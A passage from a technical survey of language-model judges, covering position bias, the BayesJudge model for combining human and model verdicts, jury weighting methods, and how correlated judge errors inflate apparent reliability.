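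The newest models have less position bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that swapping the answers hardly affected the judgments of five language models of 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These judges may also have had an easier task, because each pair had a known better answer, whereas Zarei and colleagues' summaries were very similar. Small, cheap models are the most likely to have a strong position bias. Among the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first answer's share of wins differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

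Even without position bias, a judge's correlation with reference scores can overstate how well it picks the best answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the top-scoring answer gained only 21% of what a perfect choice would have gained over a random one. Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. The judge also gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs. In a separate test on pairs, asking directly which answer was better raised the gain from 21% to 61%. This is a good reason to collect comparisons, as BayesJudge does.

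### Verdicts, error tables and position bias

BayesJudge describes each comparison of answers A and B by two numbers. The first, θ, is positive if A is better and negative if B is. The second, τ, is higher when a tie is more likely. Together they set the probabilities of the three verdicts:

P(A better) : P(tie) : P(B better) = e^θ : e^τ : e^(−θ)

With θ = 1 and τ = 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so even perfect raters can disagree about a close comparison. Both θ and τ have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

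Each human rater has an error table like the ones Dawid and Skene gave to doctors, with a row for each verdict and a column for each label. BayesJudge assumes that each rater first forms a verdict with the probabilities above and then may report it wrongly:

P(rater gives label ℓ) = Σₖ P(verdict k) × (table entry for verdict k and label ℓ)

Each row of the table has a *Dirichlet distribution*, the Beta's extension to several outcomes, and the estimated probability of a label is its share of the row's counts. A row starts with a count of 1 for the correct label and 0.05 for each of the two wrong ones, so BayesJudge initially estimates that a rater is right 91% of the time. This prior has only about as much weight as one observed label, so a single mistake lowers the estimate for that row to 48%.

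A language-model judge has no error table, only a position bias β, which is positive if the judge favours the first answer. It raises A's chances when A comes first and lowers them when A comes second:

- A first: e^(θ+β) : e^τ : e^(−θ−β)
- B first: e^(θ−β) : e^τ : e^(−θ+β)

In BayesJudge, judges differ only in β. A judge with β = 0 has the same verdict probabilities as a perfect human rater, so BayesJudge would treat a judge that tosses a coin as a perfect rater of close comparisons.

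### What showing both orders reveals

Taking the logarithm of the odds of A against B removes τ:

- A first: 2θ + 2β
- B first: 2θ − 2β

Adding the two lines gives 4θ and subtracting them gives 4β, so we can separate quality from bias by using both orders. Suppose θ = 1, β = 2 and τ = 0. The judge picks A 95% of the time when A comes first and 9% when A comes second. The log-odds of A over B are 6 and −2, which give θ = (6 − 2)/4 = 1 and β = (6 + 2)/4 = 2. If we had only the first order, an unbiased judge and a quality gap of θ = 3 would fit just as well.

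Real judges usually return a letter rather than a probability, so the system needs many comparisons. The model's equations lead to a simple way of using them. If the judge's two answers are independent once θ and τ are fixed, then

P(picks the first position both times) / P(picks the second position both times) = e^(2θ+2β) × e^(−2θ+2β) = e^(4β)

The quality gap cancels, so the ratio is the same for every comparison. A quarter of the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts therefore estimates β. Zhang and colleagues published these counts for three judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings:

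| Judge | First position both times | Second position both times | β from these counts | β from BayesJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.58 | −0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −1.67 | −2.35 |

The simple estimate nearly matches BayesJudge's for the first two judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimate depends on a single comparison, so it is very uncertain. All three judges here favour the second position, so combining them would not cancel their biases in the way Zhang and colleagues suggest. Asking each judge in both orders removes the bias.

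A judge's β may not carry over to another prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, the opposite of its bias on SummEval. Zarei and colleagues found that judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom often reversed the bias. The measured bias also depends on how researchers read the verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied 924 comparisons in which a judge did not give a verdict at the start of its reply. When they forced a verdict from the probabilities for the first word, 89.7% of the verdicts changed with the order, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish its reply.

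Swapping the order of two answers can't reveal a judge's preference for long ones, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap. The preference adds the same amount to A's score in both orders, so BayesJudge would count it as quality even if it modelled length in the same way as position, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Controlling the length of the answers works better. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons at first, and 57% after they made the models keep every summary to about a tenth of the article's length.

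Emotional tone raises the same difficulty. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

### Why forced choices hide ambiguity

Suppose 60% of raters would prefer A, 20% would call a tie and 20% would prefer B. If the system records only the raters with a preference, 75% of them choose A. A comparison with no ties, where 75% prefer A and 25% prefer B, gives the same data, so collecting more labels can't distinguish the two cases. The problem remains if raters who see a tie toss a coin, because A then gets 70% of the labels, as it would if 70% of raters preferred A and nobody saw a tie.

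In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, when raters had to choose a winner, BayesJudge still underestimated the probability of a tie by about 0.1 after 1,000 comparisons. This error disappeared when raters could report ties.

Forcing a judge to choose also gives position more influence. With β = 0.5, a judge's log-odds for a clearly better answer with θ = 2 are 5 in one order and 3 in the other, so it will usually choose that answer both times. For a near tie with θ = 0.1, the log-odds are 1.2 and −0.8, so the order usually determines its choice. Zarei and colleagues gave judges an "equal" option and had them assess the summaries on separate criteria before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% in all eight settings they tried.

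### One pass through the comparisons

BayesJudge doesn't choose whom to ask. It uses whatever human labels arrive and asks every available judge twice, once in each order. It therefore involves no Thompson sampling and no exploration, and its costs don't depend on what it has learned. For each new comparison it goes through these steps:

1. It takes 300 weighted guesses about the judges' position biases.
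2. For each guess, it finds the θ and τ that best fit the new labels, given the current error tables.
3. It gives more weight to guesses that explain the labels well.
4. If too few guesses hold most of the weight, it copies the strong ones and drops the weak ones. It then tries small random changes to all of them.
5. It averages the verdict probabilities over the guesses and picks the most probable verdict.
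6. For each rater, it adds 1 to the table entry for that verdict and the label the rater gave.

BayesJudge never re-scores a past comparison, so the counts from step 6 are final. Step 4 tests the changed guesses on a short list of recent comparisons, but this can only revise the system's beliefs about the judges. If the first 20 comparisons it counted as ties were actually wins for A, they would still make up an eighth of the counts in the "tie" row after it had counted 160 comparisons as ties. A system that kept every label could correct this by re-scoring the log with the latest tables, as expectation-maximization does. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a version.

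### A simulation with two raters and two judges

Zhang and colleagues first tested BayesJudge on 1,000 simulated comparisons, using 800 for learning and 200 for testing. A was better in 40% of them, B in 40%, and the rest were ties. An expert rater labelled the three verdicts correctly 80% to 90% of the time, and a novice 40% to 50%. Of the two judges, one had no position bias and the other had a position bias of β = 2.

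BayesJudge recovered the error tables well, with a typical error of about 0.02 per entry for both raters. It estimated β at 0.01 for the unbiased judge but only 1.40 for the biased one. A likely reason is that the prior favors quality gaps and biases of around 1 or less, whereas those in the simulation were around 2. The estimate still has the right sign and is large enough to correct most of the bias.

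On the test comparisons, BayesJudge gave the observed labels, on average, 1.7 times the probability that a version assuming β = 0 for both judges gave them. Learning the raters' error tables raised the probability by only 3%. The first gain was easy to achieve because one judge was strongly biased. On SummEval with GPT-4o-mini, the first gain was 14% and the second was 7%.

The most surprising result is that fractional counts did much worse than whole counts in step 6. Fractional counts had worked better in earlier sections, and whole counts discard the system's doubts by recording only the most probable verdict. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the estimated and true tables as the square root of the summed squared errors of all nine entries. Averaged over the two raters, this distance was 0.060 with whole counts and 0.393 with fractional ones. The researchers suggest that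 early estimates are unstable, so fractional counts spread each label over several rows.

But the simulation also favours whole counts by design. It treats the most probable verdict for each comparison as the truth, as step 6 does, and generates every rater's label from that row of the table. Suppose BayesJudge knew the verdict probabilities exactly, and every comparison was average for its type. A clear win for A would still have a 13% chance of being a tie, so fractional counts would put 13% of its label in the "tie" row. Because clear wins are common, the expert would appear to recognise only 48% of ties instead of 80%.

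The fractional version also divides up the count without using the rater's own label. Under BayesJudge's model, a rater who says "A" probably formed the verdict "A", so more of the count belongs in that row. Zhang and colleagues give the correct formula but did not test it, nor did they run a simulation in which raters form their own verdicts. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer whole counts elsewhere.

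### Experts and crowdworkers on SummEval

For SummEval, three experts and five crowdworkers had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's scores and turned them into 1,000 comparisons, with 15% of the labels being ties. They then hid one person's labels at a time on the test comparisons and predicted them from everyone else's labels and GPT-4o-mini's verdicts:

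| Method | Accuracy for experts | Accuracy for crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| majority vote | 44.8% | 64.7% |
| MACE, which infers each rater's reliability | 38.0% | 69.1% |
| BayesJudge without the language model | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| BayesJudge without the other people | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| BayesJudge | 65.3% | 42.3% |

BayesJudge is the best method for experts but much worse than majority vote for crowdworkers. Its average accuracy over all eight people is 51%, compared with 57% for majority vote and 59% for the version of BayesJudge without the language model.

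Zhang and colleagues traced the reversal to the error tables. They predicted labels from human evidence alone, but used the tables BayesJudge had learned with GPT-4o-mini included. Accuracy was 67.0% for experts and 43.3% for crowdworkers, almost the same as with the full system. Including the language model during learning had changed which group BayesJudge estimated to be reliable.

This can happen because BayesJudge has no reliability number for judges. It assumes that position bias is GPT-4o-mini's only fault, and it uses two GPT-4o-mini verdicts per comparison. The inferred verdicts therefore follow GPT-4o-mini closely, and people who often disagree with it get error tables with high error rates. GPT-4o-mini happened to agree more with the experts. If it had agreed more with the crowdworkers, the same calculation would have made the experts look unreliable. The result may satisfy someone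 who trusts experts, but BayesJudge had no independent evidence that the experts were right.

BayesJudge's uncertainty is useful for finding disputed comparisons. It had a correlation of 0.40 with the disagreement among the eight people, partly because BayesJudge had been given the same people's labels.

On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with two human labels per comparison, BayesJudge predicted 71.3% of the hidden labels, compared with 67.2% for the best competing method. The test set had about 61 comparisons and 122 labels, so the difference is five labels.

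### Two other ways to weight a jury

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use human labels to learn when each judge is reliable. They collected scores from ten language models and trained a separate predictor for each one. Each predictor uses features such as the text's length, readability and topic to estimate how likely the judge's score is to be close to a human expert's. For each new text, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by those predictions.

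One test asked whether answers stayed true to the documents they were based on. Agreement with human rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, was as follows:

| Method | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| plain average of ten judges | 0.58 |
| best single judge | 0.63 |
| fixed weights learned from human scores | 0.65 |
| judges chosen for each text | 0.68 |

Learning fixed weights accounts for 0.07 of the improvement over the plain average, and choosing judges for each text adds another 0.03. The second step helps because judges have different weaknesses. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as other judges on short answers but much worse on long ones, where the system rarely chose it.

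The method needs many human labels, and what it learns carries over only partly to new subjects. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of human labels needed for a simpler task, estimating how well one judge agrees with people overall. They draw several random sets of texts and measure how well the judge agrees with other language models on each set. People then label the set where this agreement is closest to the judge's agreement with those models on all the texts. This needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection for the same accuracy.

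*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents BT-σ, a method that uses no human labels. It gives each answer a quality score and each judge a number σ. It uses the same formula for mistakes as ATS did for its teachers, with quality in place of utility and 1/σ in place of rationality, so a judge with a lower σ makes fewer mistakes. The method first averages each judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers to remove position bias, then finds the scores and values of σ that best fit all the comparisons.

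With eight small open models on SummEval, the jury's correlation with human rankings was 0.505, compared with 0.494 for the same method with equal trust in every judge and 0.452 for a plain average of the probabilities. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504. The jury therefore did about as well as its best member, but identifying that member would have required human labels.

The learned values of 1/σ correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge matched people and at 0.90 with how consistent its preferences were. A consistent judge rarely prefers A to B and B to C but then C to A. Consistency is usually a good sign, but a biased judge can also be perfectly consistent, for example by always picking the longer answer. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a consistent majority with a shared bias from a minority that is right.

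### How shared errors make agreement look like accuracy

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models. A model used as a judge overrated weaker models because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it made the same ones.

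Using a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and ordinary language models made correlated errors, and Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts misled both.

Hossain and colleagues, whose ten judges carried about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, also tested three of the strongest models available, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

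n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is 1.4 for these three. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 93% of the time, hardly more than one judge alone.

To see what this does to a system without correct answers, suppose three judges are each right on 92% of yes/no questions. The table compares independent errors with a correlation of 0.56:

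| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| two judges are both wrong | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| two judges agree | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| an agreed verdict is right | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| reliability inferred from agreement | 92% | 97% |

The last row uses the earlier formula for three experts, which assumes independent errors and so treats the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy. The system then estimates each judge's accuracy at 97% and combines two matching verdicts as if they were independent. This gives an estimated error rate of about 1 in 830 for matching verdicts, when the actual rate is about 1 in 20. BayesJudge would also lower its trust in any human raters who noticed the mistakes.

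Low correlation between judges doesn't always mean that their majority verdicts are reliable either. Hossain and colleagues created a test in which judges with a strong position bias were increasingly wrong together. The correlation among all the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which raised the formula's estimate of the number of independent judges from 3.4 to 6.0, even though majority verdicts became less reliable.

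Comparing the judges with trusted human answers is a more dependable check. In the example above, a person who checked 60 verdicts on which the judges agreed would find about three errors on average, with a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the system's figure of one error in 830 were right, the chance of finding at least one would be 7%.
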